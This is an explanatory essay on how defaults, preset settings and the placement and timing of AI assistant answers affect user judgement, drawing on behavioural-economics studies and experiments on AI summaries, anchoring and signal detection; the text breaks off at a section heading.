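# How the Default Outputs and Settings of AI Assistants Shape User Judgement

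## What counts as a default in an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. People ask assistants for facts, product advice or help with an email, and the answers can change what they believe or do. Some of that influence comes from the words of the answer, and some may come from how it arrives, since it can be on the screen before the user has thought about the question or sit in a text box ready to send. Developers, the companies that build assistants, also decide many things in advance for users who state no preference, such as the length of a reply.

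People loosely call all of these things defaults. In behavioural economics, which studies how people make choices in practice, the word has a narrower meaning, and the best-known experiments on defaults use it in that sense. So it helps to check, case by case, whether something in an AI assistant is a default in the strict sense or only resembles one.

### The strict definition

A default is the outcome that "happens automatically if an individual remains passive" (Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, 2013).

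Pension enrolment is a familiar example of a default. A new employee who never fills in a form has no workplace pension under an opt-in scheme, but is enrolled under an opt-out scheme. Both schemes offer the same choices and differ only in what happens if the employee does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) defines the default effect as the difference in what people choose between opt-in and opt-out conditions. It cites Madrian and Shea's 2001 finding that employees were 50% more likely to take part in a retirement savings programme when enrolment was the default. If an employer instead holds up the paperwork until the employee ticks yes or no, there is no default.

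Whether something is a default depends on the outcome in question. Automatic enrolment makes joining a retirement plan the default, but not having more money at retirement, because people change jobs and withdraw their balances. Choi, Laibson and colleagues accounted for both in nine American workplace plans and estimated, in *Smaller than We Thought?*, that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income.

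DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in the supplement to *RCTs to Scale*, faced the same issue with flu vaccination. They were collecting trials by government "nudge units", teams that try to change behaviour by altering how a choice is presented while leaving the options open, and they wanted to exclude defaults. Some trials labelled as defaults did not qualify as defaults. In one type, the organisers book people an appointment for a flu shot. Patients have the appointment even if they do nothing, but they must attend to get vaccinated, so the booking is a default for having an appointment and not for having the vaccine.

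A strict default can also fail to change what people choose. Bronchetti and colleagues arranged for part of low-income Americans' tax refunds to go into savings bonds unless the filer chose otherwise, and found no detectable effect on bond purchases. Why some defaults affect choices and others don't is a separate question from what counts as a default.

### Sorting the AI cases

Preset settings clearly fit the definition. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software, describes a default nudge as preselecting an option "so that it is realized unless the decision-maker actively chooses otherwise". A menu that opens with one model already selected works this way, as would a memory feature that starts switched on, because a user who never opens the settings page gets both.

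A pre-filled draft can also be a default, depending on which outcome is being considered. If an email program places a complete reply in the message box and the user presses Send without editing it, the recipient gets the draft as written. The draft is therefore a strict default for the wording. It is not a default for sending, because a user who does nothing sends nothing. If the program sent the reply after a minute unless the user stopped it, sending would be a default too. Some writing tools show a suggested continuation in grey after the cursor. This text disappears unless the writer accepts it, so a writer who ignores it is left with only what they typed.

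Answers that appear without being requested fit the term "default" less closely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives some common examples: search engines that provide AI-generated summaries by default, writing assistants that offer unsolicited suggestions, and workplace software that may display a recommendation before users have formed a judgement. The search summary is displayed by default, but a shopper who sees one recommending a washing machine and does nothing buys nothing. The summary affects the purchase only if the shopper reads it and acts on it.

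It still seems better to keep the looser label, because calling a user's belief a default assumes that seeing an answer leads to believing it, which is what experiments have to measure. A fair objection is that a user who glances at a summary and moves on may come away believing its answer without having done anything that felt like accepting it. For quick factual questions, that comes close to the strict case.

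An assistant's usual reply to an open request is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long document about how its models should behave, includes a set of default instructions. In one example, someone asks for code without saying whether they want a detailed explanation or just something that runs. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when the user or developer has not specified a preference. Users can override some of these defaults only with an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough for others. For example, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

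*Default output* is a convenient name for the reply a user gets without having said how the assistant should handle the request. Features of the reply are strict defaults, so a user who says nothing about length gets whatever length the model tends to produce. Acting on the reply is not a strict default, because the user still has to run the code or follow the advice. The actual default can also differ from the written one, because OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The document also changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026, and such a revision can eventually alter the replies of users who have changed nothing themselves.

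These distinctions affect which research on defaults applies to AI assistants. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review, cites evidence that a nudge is particularly effective when the system assumes a choice on behalf of someone who has made no active decision. A displayed answer doesn't assume a choice for the user, so the pension figures should not be applied to search summaries. Displayed answers may still influence users strongly, but separate experiments would have to measure that effect.

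### Content and delivery

Content means the words, claims and recommendation in an answer. Delivery means everything else about how the answer reaches the user, including its position on the screen, its timing and speed, the display, and whether the user must accept it or remove it. As a rough test, content is whatever would remain after copying the answer into a plain text file. Tone counts as content because a written answer can only sound warmer by using different words, although in everyday speech tone belongs to *how* someone says a thing.

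Different people often control what an assistant says and how its answers are delivered. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also has features such as custom instructions and memory. A design team can move an answer from the side of a page to the top without retraining the model. *First Impressions* (2026) examines one aspect of delivery, the placement of AI summaries in online shopping.

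Psychologists have described several effects that could lead people to judge the same words differently.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's judgement to move towards the first value or opinion they see. In a demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates than those who saw a low one. Unlike the wheel's number, an assistant's answer usually carries some information about the question, which makes anchoring harder to tell from learning.

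*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to read or think about. People tend to take that ease as a sign of truth, so a sentence can seem more believable in crisp, dark type than in faint type. Smoother wording can also make a sentence easier to read, but it changes the content.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, describes *automation bias* as reliance on automated recommendations without adequate scrutiny. Unlike anchoring, which can happen with a number from any source, automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine.

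### Trust and reliance

Researchers testing for these effects have to decide whether to measure trust, reliance or both. Trust is a user's stated or felt confidence in an assistant, while reliance is how far the user's decision follows the assistant's output, whatever trust the user reports. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction between trust, which involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance, which concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, and they commonly measure reliance by asking for a judgement, showing the advice, and asking again.

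*Annie, Are You Okay?* collects findings in which trust and reliance did not change together. In one, trust stayed the same while reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty. In another, radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. Researchers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the label mattered depending on whether they measured only the radiologists' opinions of the advice or only their decisions.

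Relying on advice is appropriate when the advice is correct, but people don't always rely more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites work in which adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which people over-relied on AI advice that conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice, and harmed themselves and their partners in the task as a result.

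### A quick dinner recipe

Suppose a user opens an assistant and types "a quick dinner recipe", and nothing else. The reply is one recipe for tomato pasta, about 200 words long with a cheerful opening line, and it appears on the screen word by word. The user asked for none of these particulars. Here is what stood ready before the user typed:

| Settled in advance | In this reply | Content or delivery? |
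|---|---|---|
| Model | The one already selected in the menu | Both: another model would write different words, perhaps at a different speed |
| Tone | Cheerful | Content |
| Length | About 200 words | Content |
| Ingredients assumed | Wheat pasta, tinned tomatoes, Parmesan | Content |
| One option or several | One | Content if the model writes only one recipe; delivery if it writes three and the page hides two behind a button |
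| Speed of display | Word by word | Delivery |

A default can be settled in advance without anyone having chosen it. A developer may well have written guidance on tone and length, but probably nobody at the company picked pasta; the model's training made it a likely answer.

The selected model and the display speed are strict defaults because they take effect without any user action. The pasta suggestion is a default only in a looser sense, because the user has to ask about dinner first. The defaults also differ in how easily users can change them. Adding a few words to the request ("vegan, three ideas, keep it short") would alter most of the content, but hardly anything the user types will change how fast the text appears or where it sits on the page.

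A researcher could also keep the recipe's wording the same and change only how it is presented. The assistant could show the whole text at once, or wait until the user had named a dish of their own, so that they already had an alternative to the pasta in mind. A meal-planning app could put the recipe into Tuesday's slot and leave it there unless the user deleted it, which would make it a strict default for the plan. Swapping one model for another would not isolate the effect of presentation, because the words and the speed could both change. In each version, the researcher could record whether the user cooks the pasta, how good they expect it to be, and whether they look for anything else.

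In each case above, the question is whether changing only the delivery, and not the words, changes people's judgement. If it does, a developer who makes every answer accurate will still be steering people through the design of the page. Otherwise, most of the attention should go to the words.

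## Why people keep defaults, and how strong the effect is

If people choose differently on opt-in and opt-out forms that offer the same options, something other than the options must be responsible. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) discusses three possible causes. Keeping the default saves effort (*ease*). People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it (*endorsement*), or treat it as something they already have, so that leaving it feels like a loss (*endowment*).

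How to change the effect depends on why people keep the default. A simpler form should help people who keep it because switching is a chore, but it will do little for people who take the default for advice. It would be better to tell them that nobody is recommending it.

### Ease

Switching away from a default takes two kinds of effort. A person has to work out what they want instead, then carry out the switch by finding the form or making the call. A savings experiment in Afghanistan separated the effects of the two.

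Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, to give 949 of its employees a savings account on their phones. They randomly assigned each employee a starting contribution of either 0% or 5% of salary, which the employee could change to any rate between 0% and 10% at any time. They also randomly assigned whether Roshan would add nothing, 25% or 50% to whatever the employee contributed.

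After two months, 28% of the employees who started at zero were contributing, compared with 68% of those who started at 5%. Among employees with no matching money, the shares were 1% and 48%. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that the default raised participation as much as Roshan's 50% match would.

Employees could switch just by texting the human resources department. Even so, 39% of those who started at zero with the 50% match were still contributing nothing after two months, which meant turning down free money. The effort of sending a text seems unlikely to explain this.

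The researchers then tried to get employees to switch. They texted some employees their current rate and the number to call, and 6 of 224 switched that day or the next. After phone surveys about their finances, 3 of 441 switched. After a financial consultation, 54 of 469 did, and switching was most closely associated with the part of the consultation that calculated how much the employee would save at different rates. Employees who leaned towards immediate rewards in separate tests were also more likely to keep the default the lottery had assigned them. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people put off working out the right rate because it takes mental effort now and the benefit comes later.

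This seems right but incomplete. The consultation also let people switch on the spot, which may account for some of its success. Even so, it led only about one employee in nine to switch. Either an hour's help doesn't remove the mental effort, or some employees had other reasons to stay.

### Endorsement

Roshan's employees had little reason to take their starting rate as advice, because they knew a lottery had picked it. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% rate, and most people who opted in chose the 10% maximum. When the researchers asked employees why they had stayed at their default, nobody mentioned the employer. So a default can have a large effect even when people hardly take it as a recommendation.

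Most defaults, however, are chosen by somebody rather than by lottery, and people can wonder about the reason for the choice. Dinner and colleagues give the example of the Kansas Board of Education, which changed sex education from a class parents could opt out of to one they had to opt into. Parents could take that change as a sign of what the Board thought of the class.

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on this idea, covering organ donation and retirement saving. The default that policymakers choose can reveal their own attitudes, and the people offered it perceive it as the recommended course of action. People therefore have some reason to read a default as advice. However, the experiments were surveys about imagined situations, and participants lost nothing if they misjudged the policymaker's motives.

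*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2013) describes a laboratory game in which players earned money for correctly saying whether a set of nine cards held more red or more black ones. Each player saw two or five of the cards. Another participant, the default setter, got a hint about the answer that was correct 80% of the time, and then picked red or black as the default. The player could accept the default with one click or opt out and choose.

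The researchers varied what the setters earned money for. Some earned it whenever the player was right. Others earned it whenever the player said red, whatever the cards were. In a mixed condition half the setters were of each type, and players didn't know which type they had. The 288 participants played 50 rounds each:

| Setters' interests | Default matched the setter's hint | Players accepted the default |
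|---|---|---|
| Same as the player's | 98% | 90% |
| Mixed | 75% | 74% |
| Player says red | 56% | 58% |

The acceptance figures look high partly because players often accept a default that agrees with their own cards. The differences between the rows are more informative, and they show that players relied less on a default when its setter had a reason to mislead them.

Players' own information also mattered. Suppose a player has seen three black cards and two red ones, which makes black 69% likely to be the majority, and a setter with the same interests makes red the default. The cards give odds of about 2.2 to 1 for black, and the default gives odds of 4 to 1 for red. Together they make red about 64% likely, so the player should accept the default. A player who has seen four black cards and one red is 94% sure of black, and should still be about 80% sure after seeing the same default. Real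 players behaved much like this. Those with strong information of their own almost always opted out when the default contradicted it, and those with weaker information relied on defaults from setters whose interests at least partly matched theirs.

Following a default can therefore be a sensible use of information. The players' one costly mistake was that those with a moderate amount of information followed self-interested setters somewhat too often.

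Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) later published this work as *Communicating through Defaults*, with a further experiment. People were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. If endorsement worked only by passing on information, people should have followed both equally often. Something else about the default added to its influence, whether or not implied advice counts as content.

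People who see a default as an endorsement can also turn against it if they distrust whoever set it. Brown and Krishna, cited by Altmann and colleagues, argue that shoppers become sceptical of defaults set by profit-seeking firms. A customer who suspects that a computer shop preselected the expensive keyboard to increase its profit may choose another one.

### Endowment

People tend to value an object more once they own it. Dinner and colleagues suggest that defaults have a similar effect, because people think of the default as if they had already chosen it and compare the other options with it.

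One explanation for why people keep defaults draws on *query theory*, the idea that people decide by asking themselves for reasons, one side at a time. Remembering reasons for one option makes it harder to remember reasons for the other, so people who start with the default end up with more reasons to keep it than to change it.

In all three experiments, participants imagined that a contractor had just remodelled their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. For half the participants, these were incandescent bulbs, which cost $9 in all and use a lot of electricity. For the others, they were compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost $54 in all and use much less. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs with no labour charge. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were.

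Participants also typed out their thoughts before choosing and marked which bulb each thought favoured. Dinner and colleagues turned the order of the thoughts into a score:

Order = 2 × (median position of thoughts against the default − median position of thoughts for it) ÷ number of thoughts

A thought in favour of the other bulb counts as a thought against the default. If someone lists two thoughts for the default and then two against it, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1, the highest possible. The reverse order gives −1.

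As the theory predicts, participants tended to have more thoughts in favour of a bulb, and to have them earlier, when that bulb was the default. Once the analysis accounted for these thoughts, the default had no detectable effect on choice in the first experiment and a reduced effect in the second. There was little support for endorsement as an explanation, since participants who agreed that they had chosen a bulb "because the contractor appeared to want me to select that option" were no more likely to have kept the default. The evidence on effort was mixed. People's own reports of choosing the easier option predicted keeping the default in the second experiment but not in the first, and the time they took to decide did not predict it in either.

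People might choose first and think of reasons afterward, so that someone who has already settled on fluorescent bulbs mentions their good points first. To test this, Dinner and colleagues controlled the order of the reasons in a third experiment. The default effect was 39 percentage points among participants who had to list reasons for the default first, but only 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who had to start with reasons for the alternative.

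This is good evidence that the order of thoughts can cause a default effect, but the experiment had only 126 participants across four groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. The evidence for endorsement may have been weak partly because of the scenario, since a contractor who happens to have fitted one kind of bulb isn't much of an authority on energy use. People also may not know, or may not want to admit, that someone else's apparent wishes swayed them. Dinner and colleagues think each of the three mechanisms probably contributes in some situations.

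### A rule for when to switch

A simple rule puts the mechanisms together. A person switches only if

gain − (loss weight × loss) − endorsement > cost of switching

The gain is whatever the alternative does better, such as lower electricity bills from the fluorescent bulbs, and the loss is whatever the default does better, such as the $45 that the incandescent bulbs save up front. A loss weight above 1 means that people mind giving something up more than they would enjoy getting it, which is how endowment affects the choice. Endorsement is how much less the person values the alternative because someone seems to recommend the default. The effort of switching includes both filling out the form and thinking through the decision.

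Take some invented numbers: a gain of 5, a loss of 3, a loss weight of 1, no endorsement and a switching cost of 1. Changing any one of the last three can be enough to keep the person where they are:

| Change | Left side of the rule | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − (1 × 3) − 0 = 2 | 1 | Switches |
| Loss weight of 1.5 | 5 − (1.5 × 3) − 0 = 0.5 | 1 | Keeps the default |
| Endorsement of 2 | 5 − (1 × 3) − 2 = 0 | 1 | Keeps the default |
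| Switching cost of 3 | 5 − (1 × 3) − 0 = 2 | 3 | Keeps the default |

Counting how many people keep a default doesn't distinguish these cases. Small effects can also add up. The person still switches with only a loss weight of 1.2, which leaves 1.4 on the left side, or only an endorsement of 0.5, which leaves 1.5. With both, the left side falls to 0.9 and the person keeps the default.

The rule predicts that a default will matter less when people have more to gain by leaving it, and the Afghan results are consistent with this. With no matching money, the default raised participation by 47 percentage points. With the 50% match, employees who started at zero had much more reason to opt in, and the default raised participation by 29 points. The rule also accounts for distrust, because when people distrust whoever set the default, it acts as a negative endorsement and makes the alternative look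 better.

However, people don't generally do this calculation. Many of Roshan's employees probably never estimated the gain, because that was the part that took the most effort.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, about 27 percentage points more people chose an option when it was the default. For comparison, the researchers cite pooled estimates of 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges and 0.32 for telling households about their neighbours' energy use.

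The 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults. In an online experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from the non-donor default lowering agreement. Making donation the default added only 3 points compared with asking people to choose. A company that adds a default to a question that had none shouldn't expect an effect as large as the difference between opt-in and opt-out.

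The results also vary widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a clear negative effect, where fewer people chose the option when it was the default. I², which estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part, was 98%. Very large studies raise I² because chance affects their results less, but it was still 93% after Jachimowicz and colleagues dropped every study with more than 1,000 people. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what a particular default will do.

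To test whether the three mechanisms explained the differences in effect size, two trained raters judged how much ease, endorsement and endowment were likely to have contributed in each study. Effects were about 0.32 standard deviations larger for each additional point on the endorsement scale, which ran from 0 to 2. They were about 0.31 larger in studies where the raters thought endowment played a role, although this result weakened under a stricter analysis. Ratings for ease did not predict effect size.

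Ease may still matter, because the studies barely varied in how hard it was to switch, which gave the analysis little chance of finding an effect. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty can vary a great deal. In Chile, people who didn't want to be organ donors could once tick a box when renewing their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. The raters also had to guess what participants were thinking. Even when the analysis included all the ratings and study characteristics such as subject and location, I² fell only to 92%.

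Default effects varied somewhat with the subject of the choice, and were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about products than about the environment, but they had no measure of preference strength to test this.

### Having two seconds to decide

People might also keep defaults because they are short of time. A taxi passenger may leave the suggested tip alone because their flight is about to board. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave people a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity, with either "donate" or "don't donate" already selected. Some had two seconds to answer, and others had no time limit.

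Across all their experiments combined, when time was short, 78% of people donated if donation was the default and 33% if it wasn't. With more time, the figures were 61% and 51%, so the default effect shrank from 45 points to 10. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plans are filed in advance) with 637 Americans, the default made no detectable difference when people had unlimited time. Telling people about the two-second limit reduced the effect from 65 points to 46, perhaps because it made them wary.

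Part of this effect may come from people running out of time. When the two seconds ran out, the page moved on and the default took effect. In one of the experiments, the average decision time in the short condition was 2.0 seconds, the limit itself, which suggests that many people hadn't managed to click anything. That is still a real default effect for anyone whose form times out, but it is weaker evidence about whether hurrying changes what people want. The stakes were also tiny, and in one experiment the donation was imaginary.

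The light-bulb study's result seems to conflict with this, since people who decided quickly were no more likely to keep the default. White and colleagues point out that the "fast" group took about 20 seconds, which is plenty of time to read two options and pick one.

Roshan's employees are harder to explain, because they had six months and about half of them still never changed their savings rate. The reason may be that choosing a savings rate takes a calculation, which people can keep putting off, whereas deciding whether to give away 10 cents takes only a few seconds. Extra time probably weakens a default only when people use it to decide.

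### How much of the effect survives

A default that clearly changes people's first choice may have less effect on what they do later. Choi and colleagues, for example, found a small long-run gain in saving in American workplace pensions. The effect in the Afghan experiment lasted somewhat better. After six months, Roshan stopped matching contributions and made every employee choose again whether to go on saving. Of those who had started at 5%, 50% said yes, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. However, the surveys were too imprecise to establish whether the default had raised people's total savings or only moved money into this account.

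The average effect in published research may also be too high, because researchers may be more likely to publish experiments that worked. The debate has centred on nudges in general, of which defaults are one kind. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average of d = 0.43. Two other teams, one led by Barnabás Szászi and the other by Maximilian Maier (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*), reanalysed the data with methods that try to correct for missing studies, and both got an average close to zero.

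*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a later reanalysis on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology research, argues that many people have misread these corrections. Both methods assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve, with as many above the average as below it. Yet 91% of the published effects are positive. If the average is near zero, a bell curve would have about as many negative effects as positive ones, which would imply that researchers found many negative effects and left them unpublished. But it's also possible that most nudges do very little, a few work well and hardly any backfire. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is true.

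The corrected models also allow for many nudges that work. Replication Index calculates that the positive true effects average 0.44 under Szászi's model and 0.26 under Maier's. But someone designing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive, so they need the average that includes the failures.

The dispute settles little about defaults. The pooled studies include interventions as different from defaults as serving larger portions in a cafeteria, so the overall average could be zero even if defaults worked well. But Jachimowicz and colleagues' 0.68 is also an average of mostly published results. Their check for missing studies suggested, if anything, that larger effects were missing, and filling in the gaps raised the average to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The true average could well be lower than 0.68, by an unknown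 amount.

The best evidence for default effects comes from some large preregistered experiments, including the one in Afghanistan, whose results can't be biased by other researchers' unpublished studies. Other careful experiments, such as Bronchetti and colleagues' work on tax refunds, found no effect. Defaults can clearly have large effects, but the average effect is a poor guide to whether a new default will have a large one.

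### Predictions for AI assistants

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so what follows is prediction.

If *ease* is at work, people will keep the preselected model even when the menu is one click away, because the hard part is finding out which model would suit them better. A reminder that the menu exists should lead few people to switch, as with the text messages in Afghanistan. Showing people how two models answer their own questions should lead more of them to switch. People should also keep a drafted email more often when a replacement would take ten minutes to write than when it would be one line long.

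If users treat a default as an *endorsement*, they should keep it more often when they think the developer shares their goals, and when they know little about the subject. A user who suspects that the company chose a cheaper model to save money should be quicker to change it. If the company told users that it had picked their setting at random, this part of the effect should mostly disappear, leaving any effect of ease and endowment.

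*Endowment* should matter most for drafts. A user who finds a finished reply in the message box will tend to think first of reasons to leave it unchanged, and asking them beforehand what they wanted to say should weaken this effect. Endowment probably matters much less for something like the speed at which text appears, since few users will think of that speed as an option they have.

Time pressure should make users more likely to keep a draft that goes out automatically unless they stop it. It should make them less likely to use a suggestion in grey text, because they have to accept the suggestion to include it and may run out of time. The exception is when accepting takes one keystroke and typing the sentence takes thirty, since accepting then saves a hurried writer effort.

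## AI answers shown before the user has judged

Someone shopping for a camera may see an AI summary of the customer reviews before reading any of them. The summary may change how the shopper judges the camera, even though it isn't strictly a default. It could anchor the shopper's judgement of everything they read afterwards. It could also make a little evidence feel like enough, or give an answer to someone who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

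Some experiments keep the wording of an AI answer fixed and change when or where people see it, so any difference in judgement comes from timing or placement. Others compare people who see an AI answer with people who see none. That comparison measures the assistant's overall effect, but it can't separate the effect of the answer's timing from that of its content.

### Moving the same summary

*First Impressions* tested Amazon's review summaries on 278 Americans. They rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, imagining that a friend had asked them to buy each one. Everyone began with the seller's description. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step they rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

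The researchers made opposite versions of Amazon's real summaries by reversing only the judgements, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews across the four products, including pairs that disagreed.

To measure influence, the researchers took the change in a rating after each source and counted it as positive if it went in the source's direction. A one-point fall after a negative summary therefore scores +1. On average, the summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points. The fitted model gives these shifts for someone whose earlier rating was average:

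| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary had more than twice as much influence when it came first. Positive summaries had little influence in either position, perhaps because the seller's description had already made the ratings fairly high.

The customer reviews moved ratings by about the same amount whether they came first or second. They could therefore overturn an opinion formed from the AI summary, while the summary had much less effect on an opinion formed from the reviews. When the two sources disagreed, 46% of people's ratings of how they felt stayed the same after they read the summary second, compared with 23% after they read the reviews second.

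In *First Impressions*, only the AI summary gained influence by being shown first. The paper's broader conclusion, that people anchor on whichever source they see first, fits the results less well. Some of the summary's gain may be reasonable, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, and someone who has read four angry reviews has grounds to doubt a cheerful summary of customer opinion. But everyone had seen the same material by the end, so the order should not have affected their final opinions. If the reviews had equal influence in both orders and the summary had more when it came first, people who saw the summary first must have ended with opinions closer to it.

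Participants ranked the reviews as the most helpful source, well ahead of the description and the AI summary, which ranked about equally. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." In about two thirds of cases, the source a participant ranked higher had also moved their rating more. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved their rating more, and in about 5% the reverse was true.

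The researchers take this as a sign that people don't notice how much the summaries influence them. That may be too strong, because a source can help without changing anyone's mind, for instance by confirming an opinion. Still, a company that only asked shoppers what they thought of its AI summaries would underestimate the effect. The purchases were imaginary, and the altered summaries were more one-sided than most real ones, so the size of the effect on actual shopping is uncertain.

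In a larger experiment, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral results. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew on those results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The experiment varied whether the summary appeared at the top of the page or in the middle.

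The summaries contained only information that was already in the results. Even so, on a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Moving the summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by another 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 points for benefits, though the shift for benefits was too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the summary had no detectable effect on what people intended to eat or drink, which policies they supported, or how much they trusted the summary.

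This is good evidence that delivery alone can change attitudes a little, but weaker evidence for anchoring, because people may be more likely to read a summary when it is at the top. The participants also couldn't click on anything. On a real search page, someone who finds an answer at the top can leave without reading further, which might make position matter more.

The content of an early answer also matters. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people in Russia respond aloud to moral dilemmas after hearing a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system. On most dilemmas, the voice gave an answer that went against the usual view. Participants conformed more when it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it gave only an answer. With the reasoning, conformity was close to that of another group, who heard actors unanimously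 give the unusual answer. Both AI groups heard the answer before giving their own, so the difference came from what the voice said.

### How much evidence seems enough

An AI answer can change how people judge without changing how often they are right. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill. A doctor who diagnoses everyone and a doctor who diagnoses no one are both right half the time, but they make opposite mistakes. *Signal detection theory* measures separately how well people can distinguish two things and how readily they say yes.

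It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often people say yes when the right answer is yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often they say yes when the right answer is no. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well someone tells the two cases apart, where 0 means no better than chance. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence they need before saying yes. It is 0 for someone with no leaning, positive for someone reluctant to say yes, and negative for someone quick to say it.

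Take an invented case in which an analyst checks 100 genuine matches and 100 false ones, first without an AI recommendation and then with one:

| | Genuine matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 | 84% |
| With AI | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% |

With the AI, z(0.93) is 1.48 and z(0.31) is −0.50. Their difference, d′, is still almost 2, while c falls to about −0.5. The analyst now misses 7 genuine matches instead of 16, but accepts nearly twice as many false ones. Accuracy drops by only three points, but if each match identified a suspect, the number of wrongly accused people would almost double.

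In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this kind of shift among 290 people in Britain. In each round, participants saw 16 words, some included to mislead them, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. One group worked alone. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with extra material. The last group got *hypothesis-driven* help, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

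| Type of help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not clearly different from zero) |

All three kinds of recommendation made people more willing to say that a theme was present. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed detectably between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The shift was largest in the group that got a recommendation with an explanation. The groups that got a recommendation alone or with an explanation also lowered their criterion between practice and testing, but the unaided and hypothesis-driven groups did not.

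Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on the task. The baseline value of c in their model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. A fall of 0.19 or even 0.34 moved them closer to the neutral point but still left them well short of it. That could be an improvement where a miss is as bad as a false alarm, though probably not in a criminal investigation. People also decided faster when they got only a recommendation, taking 29 seconds per decision on average, compared with 49 seconds with hypothesis-driven help.

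The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of how a recommendation is presented from the effect of what it says. If the AI recommended "yes" more often than participants would have chosen it themselves, anyone who followed the AI would become readier to say yes, whatever the screen layout. It is also unclear whether hypothesis-driven help avoids the problem, because the gap between −0.09 and −0.19 is small given that each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

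Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion, c, did not differ. Benk and Miller infer that expertise does not protect against the shift. To show that, they would need to compare how far the recommendations moved the criterion for people with more knowledge and for people with less. The participants were also members of the public, not professional analysts.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

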